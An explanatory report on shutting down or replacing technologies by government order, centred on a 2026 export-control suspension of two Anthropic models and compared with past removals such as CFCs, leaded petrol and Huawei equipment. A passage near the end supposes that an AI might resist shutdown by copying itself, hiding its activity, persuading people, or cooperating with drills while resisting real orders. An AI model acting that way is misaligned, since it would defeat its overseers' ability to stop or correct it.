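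The department had other advantages. Claude kept running while staff tested the replacements, so they could compare the two and move one workflow at a time. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such overlap when the government forced the suspension of those models in June. The department could also expect Anthropic's help, since Amodei had repeatedly offered it and Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

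An ordinary business might change models faster than the Pentagon did, since it does not need clearances or classified networks. A company that uses AI only to draft emails could probably switch in a day. But if an order covered all the most capable models, Maven's users would lose ChatGPT and Grok too. They would have to use weaker models or have analysts read the reports themselves, and the Pentagon did not have to try either on a large scale in 2026.

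## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within about five hours of receiving a government directive. Fable 5, the one on general release, had been available for three days and stayed off for more than 18 days. The shutdown shows how quickly a company can stop a model that customers reach over the internet. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if people had relied on the model for years or had nothing similar to switch to.

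### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only vetted partners could use it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The partners used it to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

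On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells access to its models, told American officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The rest of the day went as follows:

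| 12 June, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | The export-control directive arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

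The arrival time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown, a site that tracks outages, has copies of both notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the directive. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the directive by taking the warning seriously and either fixing the problem or pausing access. A source at Anthropic said officials had demanded the withdrawal without explaining the threat.

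### The reason and the objection

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the directive that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

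Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, and other public models could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It said applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading AI companies.

Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result, later ran its own tests on several less capable models and found that they could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted, though she had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), found Anthropic's objection awkward because the company had described its models' abilities as dangerous. Anthropic could be right on both points, since a model can have dangerous abilities that a particular weakness does not expose.

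The government has said less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

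### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch the models off for Americans. But under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains this "deemed export" rule. Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, but blocking whole countries would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle needed a licence while an American on holiday in Paris did not.

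The definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know users' immigration status as well as their citizenship. An online service typically has a user's email address, payment details and rough location, which establish neither. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone.

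Business customers made the problem harder because Anthropic often cannot identify the people who use those customers' products. Anthropic did know which organisations had Mythos 5, but those organisations employed foreigners, and so did Anthropic.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and users. That ability would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not tell which accounts to suspend. Anthropic could have suspended fewer accounts if it had collected proof of nationality from every user in advance, but that would be very intrusive preparation for one unusual kind of order. Steptoe also points out that global firms might have to decide which staff can use which tools based on citizenship.

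### What customers noticed

People who opened a new session got their default model or Opus 4.8, the most capable Claude model still generally available. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name got an error, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces.

Many customers reached Fable 5 through another company. Vercel, which hosts websites and passes requests to AI models, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Netlify, which offers a similar service, posted a notice about failing requests seven and a half hours after Anthropic's. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although Fable 5 did not return for another 16 days. An estimate of the damage based on outage records would therefore be much too low.

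Some software companies hid the interruption from their customers by switching models for them. Cosmic kept its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) running by moving them to Opus 4.8. Not everyone found the older models good enough. *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on the technology site ServeTheHome, describes its writer's software development workflow, which was making solid progress on Fable 5. It reports that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work, which had stopped.

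Customers also had to work out whether they were using the suspended models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to check their internal tools, suppliers, routing rules and aliases, which are labels that stand in for a model's name. Software set to use the newest model could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone at the company deciding to adopt it.

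Security firms complained most loudly. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the restriction left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

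Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said each day of the directive disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, so either it had come to rely on the model very quickly or its lawyers were exaggerating the harm.

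Nobody appears to have published how many people were using Fable 5 when it stopped, how many requests failed or what the interruption cost. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. There is also no systematic comparison of how well customers' work went before and after they changed models.

It is unclear whether the fallback model, Opus 4.8, had enough capacity. According to a status log on IsDown (2026), Anthropic reported a rise in errors on the model 73 minutes after it announced the suspension. A rush of displaced users might have caused the errors, but Opus 4.8 had also had errors on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out.

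### Return in stages

On 18 June four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick to explain by 26 June what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

On that date Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. He listed in an annex more than 100 American companies and government agencies that could use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It was not clear to the public which companies were on it, according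 to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. Lutnick approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, which also avoided the nationality checks that had caused the worldwide shutdown. He could not do the same for Fable 5, because anyone could sign up to use it.

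The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on these terms, according to Anthropic:

- Users worldwide could reach it through Anthropic's own apps and developer platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as soon as possible.
- Most paid plans included it for up to half of a user's weekly allowance until 7 July. After that, users had to pay for it with credits.
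- A new safeguard blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests instead.

Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners in the United States and abroad.

The new safeguard was much narrower than the shutdown, restricting one kind of behavior and leaving the rest of the model in use. But it was not ready on 12 June, and Anthropic needed part of the next two and a half weeks to build it and have the government test it.

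Some customers did not return to Fable 5 when it became available again. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) explains that Cosmic had moved agents to Opus 4.8 and left them there unless their owners switched them back. A short suspension can therefore change which model a program uses long after the order ends, especially if the owner never noticed the first change.

### A fast stop in easy conditions

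Access ended nine hours after the government's first demand. The binding directive arrived about halfway through that period, so it took about as long to arrive as to carry out. The technical work may have taken much less than the remaining four and a half hours, because Anthropic spent some of the evening talking to officials.

The speed of the suspension depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey an order with a doubtful legal basis. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to apply export controls to such access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked the power. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out these doubts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company that went to court first might have kept its model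 running for days or weeks, at the risk of prosecution.

The suspension was also unusually easy for customers to adapt to. On the Monday before the release they were using Opus 4.8 or something like it, and on the Saturday after the shutdown they could go back to it. They still had their old prompts, and Anthropic had been running the older models for the public only days earlier.

After three years, customers would have rewritten their prompts, dropped checks that no longer seemed necessary and built the model into products they sold to others. The model they had used before might also be gone. Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both about a year old, on 15 June, in the middle of the suspension. A company that tested one of today's models as a fallback could easily find it gone by 2029.

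Over time, rival companies would probably have produced models as good as the banned one, which would help customers. But switching would still take time. The Pentagon had rival models available from the first day and took seven months to remove Claude.

If all the leading models stopped together, customers could not replace one with another. A more limited failure occurred on 23 June, when several Claude models briefly had faults at once, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Anyone who had replaced Fable 5 with another Claude model could have lost that one too, though they could still have switched to OpenAI or Google.

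A broader government order was also plausible. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were below Mythos's level. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do what Amazon had reported. An order based on those abilities would have had to cover these two models, which were the main fallbacks. Security teams would then have had to use weaker tools or search for flaws by hand, while anyone who had already downloaded a capable model, including an attacker, could have kept using it.

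## Cost, time and substitutes compared

The quickest of the seven cases took nine hours and the slowest took decades. Early cost estimates were sometimes far too low and sometimes too high, and research on other regulations and projects helps explain why. No single advantage, such as a ready substitute or full funding, guaranteed a quick removal. A halt to all advanced AI would require society to give up the work that the technology does, which none of the seven cases required.

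In this table, "unknown" means that nobody appears to have published a figure. The row on two-digit years covers only American federal agencies.

| Case | Kind of removal | Who ordered it | Who paid | First and latest cost figures | First deadline and actual end | Substitute at the order | Residual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE in rural America | vendor swap | Congress and the FCC | federal government, after a long delay | $1.8 billion; $4.98 billion (final cost unknown) | July 2024; unfinished, last deadline May 2027 | yes | equipment at unfinished carriers, amount unknown |
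| Huawei in Britain | vendor swap | British government | operators | £500 million for BT; final cost unknown | core: January 2023, BT finished late; all 5G: end of 2027, unfinished | yes | fibre networks, partly under a 35% limit |
| CFCs | substitution | members of the Montreal Protocol | industry and customers, with aid for poorer countries | $3.55 per kg; $2.45 per kg (American forecasts, final cost unknown) | industrial countries: 2000, ended 1996; developing countries: 2010 | for some uses | old foam and equipment, feedstocks, illegal production |
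| Leaded petrol in the United States | substitution | EPA | refiners and drivers | $608 million for 1986; final cost unknown | no early date for full removal; road fuel ended 1996 | yes | small aircraft, farm machinery, boats, racing cars |
| Two-digit years | mostly repair in place | White House budget office, with a date set by the calendar | taxpayers | $2.3 billion; $8.38 billion | 1 January 2000; on time, with few exceptions | yes, known repairs | programs that guess the century |
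| Claude at the Pentagon | vendor swap | President Trump and the Defense Secretary | the department and its contractors | unknown | 27 August 2026; about 5 October 2026 | on sale, but not yet on classified networks | unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | temporary stop | Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | unknown | 2:30 pm on 12 June 2026; about 10 pm, lifted on 30 June | yes, slightly older models | none reported |

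The last column is the least reliable because official counts include only what the removal order covers. In August 2026 a House inquiry found that Chinese telecom companies had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns, as DiMolfetta reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (2026). The rural carriers could remove every listed radio and still leave such footholds in place.

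### What the figures allow

Only three cases have two cost figures to compare. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives:

- rural carriers: 4.98 ÷ 1.8 = 2.8
- two-digit years: 8.38 ÷ 2.3 = 3.6
- CFCs: 2.45 ÷ 3.55 = 0.7

None of these ratios compares a forecast with the final cost. The year 2000 ratio comes closest, because agencies gave its second figure two weeks before the date change. The carriers' second figure is an approved estimate, and both CFC figures are forecasts, the later one for a much stricter target.

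More of the cases can be compared by dividing the time taken by the time allowed. The Pentagon took about 220 days instead of 181, a ratio of 1.2. The rural carriers had at most 24 months from approval under the original rules and will have had 58 by the last deadline, a ratio of 2.4. Industrial countries ended CFC production in about 0.6 of the time they had allowed themselves in 1990. Fable 5 has the highest ratio, 6, because officials demanded its withdrawal within 90 minutes and users lost access after nine hours. The ratios therefore measure how realistic each deadline was more than how quickly people worked.

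Ranking the cases by total cost would be misleading. The $4.98 billion for rural carriers includes network upgrades, while the $8.38 billion for federal software leaves out upgrades that agencies would have bought anyway. The $608 million for leaded petrol is one year's refining cost in 1983 dollars, and BT's £500 million covers only one company. The totals also leave out most of what users gained or lost, such as the higher price of asthma inhalers after the CFC ban and drivers' savings on maintenance once they stopped using leaded petrol.

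### Why regulations often cost less than forecast

American regulators have overestimated the total cost of their rules more often than they have underestimated it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared official forecasts with later studies for 25 rules, most of them American rules on pollution or workplace safety. A forecast counted as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five, and there was too little evidence to judge the other six.

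One reason is that companies find methods the regulator did not expect. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of them, companies had complied in ways substantially different from the forecast. Electronics makers did this when they stopped washing circuit boards instead of buying a new solvent.

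Some rules also cost less than forecast because they achieved less. American steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA's forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution avoided were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. A technology removal can likewise look cheap because some of the equipment was never replaced.

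The way agencies prepare forecasts may also push them upwards. A company that thinks an estimate is too low has a reason to complain before the rule is final, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain about one that is too high. Agencies also base many estimates on a method that already works, which companies will use only if they find nothing cheaper.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, doubts that frequent overestimates prove a bias. Suppose a rule has a four-in-five chance of costing $80 million and a one-in-five chance of costing $180 million because something goes badly wrong. An unbiased forecaster will predict the average, $100 million, and be too high four times out of five.

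Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can mislead too. If the forecast is $100 million and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is right on average. But the two possible ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the forecaster appears to overestimate by a third.

Simpson found only 18 usable pairs of figures and could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average. A sample that small might easily miss a real bias. But a 2005 government review he cites also found a fairly even split, with 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. There is stronger evidence that regulators forecast badly than that they consistently forecast too high.

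### Why projects often cost more

Large projects have a worse record. Of those the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has studied, from Olympic games to nuclear power stations, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. The average cost overrun was 62%.

Software projects follow a different pattern, in which most go reasonably well and a few go extremely badly. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median project was on budget, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. One job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

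Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that overruns roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme results become rarer only slowly. From their best fit, the share of these projects that cost more than *x* times their estimate is:

share = (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

This gives about 41% for projects that cost more than four times their estimate and 12% for those that cost more than ten times. The most extreme overruns were more common than the formula implies. Actual overruns may also be worse than the sample shows, because it leaves out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers contacted provided data.

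Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this pattern of overruns arises because components depend on each other. A fault in one component forces changes in the parts connected to it, which can force further changes. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions can produce the pattern. In a small example from the rural carriers' work, an incompatible router held up Pine Telephone's whole new network.

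An organisation replacing one AI model might reasonably hope for an overrun near the median, but a government that orders thousands of organisations to do so should budget for the average, because some of them will have extreme overruns. An earlier study, *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013), found a much smaller average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, but one in six of them overran by an average of 200%.

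Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that new technology seemed to lower the cost of regulations but rarely made public projects cheaper than expected. Part of the reason is probably that the estimates come from interested parties. A company facing a regulation gains from a high estimate, which might weaken the rule, while an agency and its contractors gain from a low one, which helps get their project approved. Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York for decades, reportedly gave low estimates on purpose and asked for more money once construction had begun.

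Honest planners can underestimate costs too. If they choose the option with the lowest estimated cost for each part of a project, they will tend to pick options whose costs were underestimated. Economists call this the "winner's curse".

Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges argued in The American Prospect in 1997 that forecasters overestimate the cost of preventing pollution but underestimate the cost of cleaning it up. The average cleanup under Superfund, the American programme for contaminated land, cost 44% more than planned. A factory can redesign its process to stop releasing a chemical, while a cleanup crew has to deal with whatever it finds in the ground.

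Their evidence on prevention is weaker than it looks because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, some of it comes from industry's own forecasts, which companies may inflate, and some compares two forecasts instead of a forecast and a result. But the distinction between prevention and cleanup is useful for technology removal, where prevention means ending new supply and cleanup means dealing with what people have already installed.

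### Which pattern fits each case

The rural carriers and the federal agencies had to deal with technology they had already installed. Their first estimates were far too low, and neither group knew in detail what it had to change when it made them. The carriers' later, approved estimates may have been too high, because once the government had promised to reimburse them, they had good reason to list every cost they could foresee.

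Outside experts forecast the year 2000 work no better than the federal agencies did. Gartner's forecast was too high by about the same factor as the agencies' first figure was too low. Before an organisation has a good inventory, its staff and its critics can both be badly wrong, in opposite directions.

CFCs and leaded petrol only partly fit the regulatory pattern. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) used market prices to work out the cost of the last and most expensive cuts in American CFC use. A 1986 forecast substantially overestimated this cost for CFC-11 and CFC-12, partly because the forecasters did not expect the main replacement for CFC-12 to be available. But it slightly underestimated the cost for CFC-113, the solvent used on circuit boards, and a 1988 forecast appears to have been too low for CFCs generally. Northern Telecom's large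 savings on solvent were therefore a poor guide to what the most reluctant users would pay.

Opponents of the ban forecast much higher costs. Before production ended, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, published *The High Cost Of Cool*, which put the cost for American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. There is no total of what owners later paid, so this forecast can't be checked against the actual cost.

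Harrington and colleagues judged that the EPA's 1985 cost forecast for leaded petrol was about right, though nobody had recalculated the cost afterwards. Refiners cut leaded production faster than expected, and the price gap between leaded and unleaded petrol narrowed as the agency had predicted. World oil prices then collapsed, which hid any effect of the rule on fuel prices.

BT has not published a final cost for removing Huawei's equipment, and there are no cost figures for the two AI cases. Replacing an AI model is mostly software work, so the record of IT projects is probably the best guide to its cost. Many users would spend about what they expected, but a few with many connected workflows could spend several times what they expected.

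### What made a removal quick

A ready substitute helps, but it was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for quick removal. Rural carriers could buy Ericsson or Nokia radios from the start and are still not finished. Refiners knew how to make unleaded petrol in 1973, 23 years before the American ban on leaded road fuel. Industrial countries, however, agreed to cut CFCs before factories were producing the main new refrigerant on a large scale, and ended CFC production within nine years.

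Governments can cut off new supply more easily when a technology has few producers, but this does little about equipment that customers already own. Having few producers made CFCs easier to control. Only a few companies made lead additives too, yet leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. Just two companies made the equipment that rural carriers had to remove, but it was already in the carriers' networks. The two-digit year was in software from a great many organisations, and they still repaired most of the important systems in time.

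Upfront funding also has a mixed record. Emergency money from Congress helped federal agencies finish their year 2000 repairs. The long wait for full funding plainly delayed the rural carriers, but they did not finish quickly once it came. BT moved nearly all its core traffic off Huawei equipment without a subsidy.

A fixed date seems to have been very effective for the year 2000 problem, but no regulator could have moved that date. The rural carriers had legal deadlines, which the FCC repeatedly extended. A legal deadline holds only if the regulator is willing to let people suffer the consequences of missing it. The treaty deadlines for CFCs also changed repeatedly, but members kept bringing them forward, and users finished early.

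Speed depended at least as much on how much work had to be done at each place that used the technology. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 from its own systems, so the stop took hours. Pentagon staff and contractors had to rebuild workflows, which took months. Rural carriers had to send crews up towers, which took years. Replacing leaded petrol depended largely on drivers scrapping their old cars.

The year 2000 repairs do not fit this explanation well, because programmers had to change thousands of separate systems and still finished. With seven cases and at least five possible causes, it is easy to find an explanation that fits most of the cases. None of these factors reliably predicts how long the next removal will take.

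### Asbestos, a removal that stalled

The seven cases are a biased sample. Each order took effect, and most of the removals eventually succeeded or are well advanced. Governments are also more likely to order a removal when they think it is possible. A study that included blocked and abandoned orders would probably make removal look harder.

The American ban on asbestos is one of the orders that failed. The EPA banned most products containing asbestos in 1989 because its fibres cause lung cancer and other deadly diseases. Two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban. It ruled that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Substitutes already existed for many of the products.

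The EPA did not issue another ban until March 2024. That ban covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gives some chlorine makers up to 12 years to stop using it. The agency then considered rewriting the rule, which might have taken two and a half years, but dropped the idea in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

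Chemical companies' associations challenged the new ban as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning an injury from the rule that the court could remedy. The ban stands, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. Engelhardt noted that other judges of the same court had overturned a similar EPA rule earlier in the year, and he left open what that might mean for future cases.

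The rule is the first asbestos ban under the country's main chemicals law to survive an appeal (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). It does not cover the asbestos already in buildings, which workers can still disturb during repairs or demolition.

American companies gave up almost all new use of asbestos without a general ban. Annual consumption fell by more than 99% from its peak in the early 1970s, largely because sick workers sued manufacturers and customers stopped wanting the product. Lawsuits and insurers might also persuade companies to stop using a dangerous AI system, even if a court struck down a government order to do so. The decline in asbestos use took decades, which would be far too slow in an emergency.

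Selection also affects the research on costs. Few rules use market incentives such as tradable permits, but eight of the 25 that Harrington and colleagues studied did, and costs were clearly lower than forecast for seven of those eight. Companies under such rules have more freedom to find cheap methods. The eight include the rules on CFCs and leaded petrol, so the study is not independent evidence about those two cases.

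### How AI differs from the older technologies

CFCs had five main uses, and a few expert committees could examine them one at a time. A single AI model may summarise patients' records, write software for a bank and answer a shop's customers, and nobody has a full list of its tasks. A government could not put thousands of applications through the CFC treaty's procedure for essential uses within a few days. The same versatility also makes it easier to switch vendors, since another general model can take over many tasks at once.

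AI models also do not wear out. Drivers gradually scrapped cars that ran on leaded petrol, and refrigerators containing CFCs eventually broke down. A downloaded model can run indefinitely, and anyone who has it can make another copy for almost nothing. People may abandon it for a better model, but a government could not rely on age to remove it. Controlling the hardware might work better, because the largest models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

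The usual substitute for an AI model is another AI model. Switching models helps when a government objects to a particular supplier, as the Pentagon did, but much less when it objects to something the model can do, because the replacement may be able to do it too. Programmers who now use AI to find and rewrite code could also lose one of their best tools for removing the model.

Finally, an AI system might act against its own shutdown. In the older cases only people resisted, such as drivers who put leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded and factories that secretly made CFC-11. A capable AI system might copy itself to another computer, hide what it was doing or persuade someone to keep it running. The reporting duties in the AI Kill Switch Act are partly intended to address this risk.

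Two of the most useful methods from the older cases become risky if an AI system might resist. BT and the Pentagon both kept the old system running while they moved work to the new one. Doing the same with a hostile AI system would give it time to act. Year 2000 testers could set a clock forward and trust the result, because a payroll program runs the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI system that recognised a shutdown drill might cooperate with it and then resist the real order.

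### A general halt has no precedent here

A halt to all advanced AI would remove a technology without a substitute. None of the seven cases did this overall, and they included only small examples of it. American users of one asthma inhaler had no equivalent for seven years, and some teams funded by the nuclear weapons agency had to pause their work when they lost Claude.

The table mostly shows the costs of changing from one technology to another. In a general halt to AI, the main cost would be work left undone, or done more slowly and less well, especially where people had lost the skills to take over. Official forecasts are poorly suited to estimating this cost. Harrington and colleagues list "disrupted production" among the costs that American regulators do not normally count.

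One reply is that governments are much more likely to order partial shutdowns, and the record of past removals is a reasonable guide to those. Both AI orders in 2026 targeted one company, and customers could turn to other models each time. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let officials slow or restrict a system before shutting it down. An organisation that prepares to lose one supplier is preparing for the most likely kind of order.

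This is a good argument about where to start, but partial orders can spread. An order against Fable 5's abilities, if applied consistently, might also have covered its main fallbacks. A hospital with contracts for three AI models would be well protected against a dispute with one supplier. If an order covered all three, the hospital would need staff who could still read and summarise the records themselves.

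## Skills lost while a technology is in use

People who rely on a technology can lose two kinds of knowledge. They may forget how to do the work without it, so when a hospital's AI model stops, nobody can summarise a long record quickly. They may also forget how the technology was built, and then nobody can repair it or be sure what will break when they remove it.

The evidence on the first kind of loss is recent and mixed. The second has a well-known example in the American nuclear weapons programme.

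### Doctors who had grown used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It was switched on only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations in the three months or so after the tool arrived with examinations in the three months or so before. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795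 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the result. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if their first few months had been unusually good by chance.

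The study's result is harder to interpret because, even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found alone before it was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also become worse at working without it.

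The doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten a skill they had practised for decades. If the AI was responsible, they more likely became less attentive while expecting it to help. Their attention might recover soon after the AI was removed.

A Norwegian trial supports this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

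| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial rules out only a large lasting loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved simply because they had been doing the job for longer.

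Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were switching between working with AI and without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, as they would after a shutdown. The Norwegian result is therefore the better guide to what happens after a removal. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

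### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well. According to *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

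A larger study found that handling skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience. A long-haul captain may have thousands of hours in the air but make only a few landings a month.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard required for an airline pilot's licence. This suggests that a licence and years of experience do not guarantee that someone can take over from a machine. It does not prove that the pilots had got worse, because Gillen had no earlier scores for them.

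Some pilots avoid practising flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor their flights, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). An office worker whose manager measures her output might avoid working without AI for a similar reason.

If other work resembles flying, people who lose an AI model may still do each step of a task well but struggle to keep track of the whole. An intelligence analyst might read a single field report as well as before, but have trouble remembering what a hundred of them said about the same convoy.

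### Learning a skill with AI help

The doctors and pilots had learned their skills before automation took over part of the work. People who start with AI may never acquire those skills.

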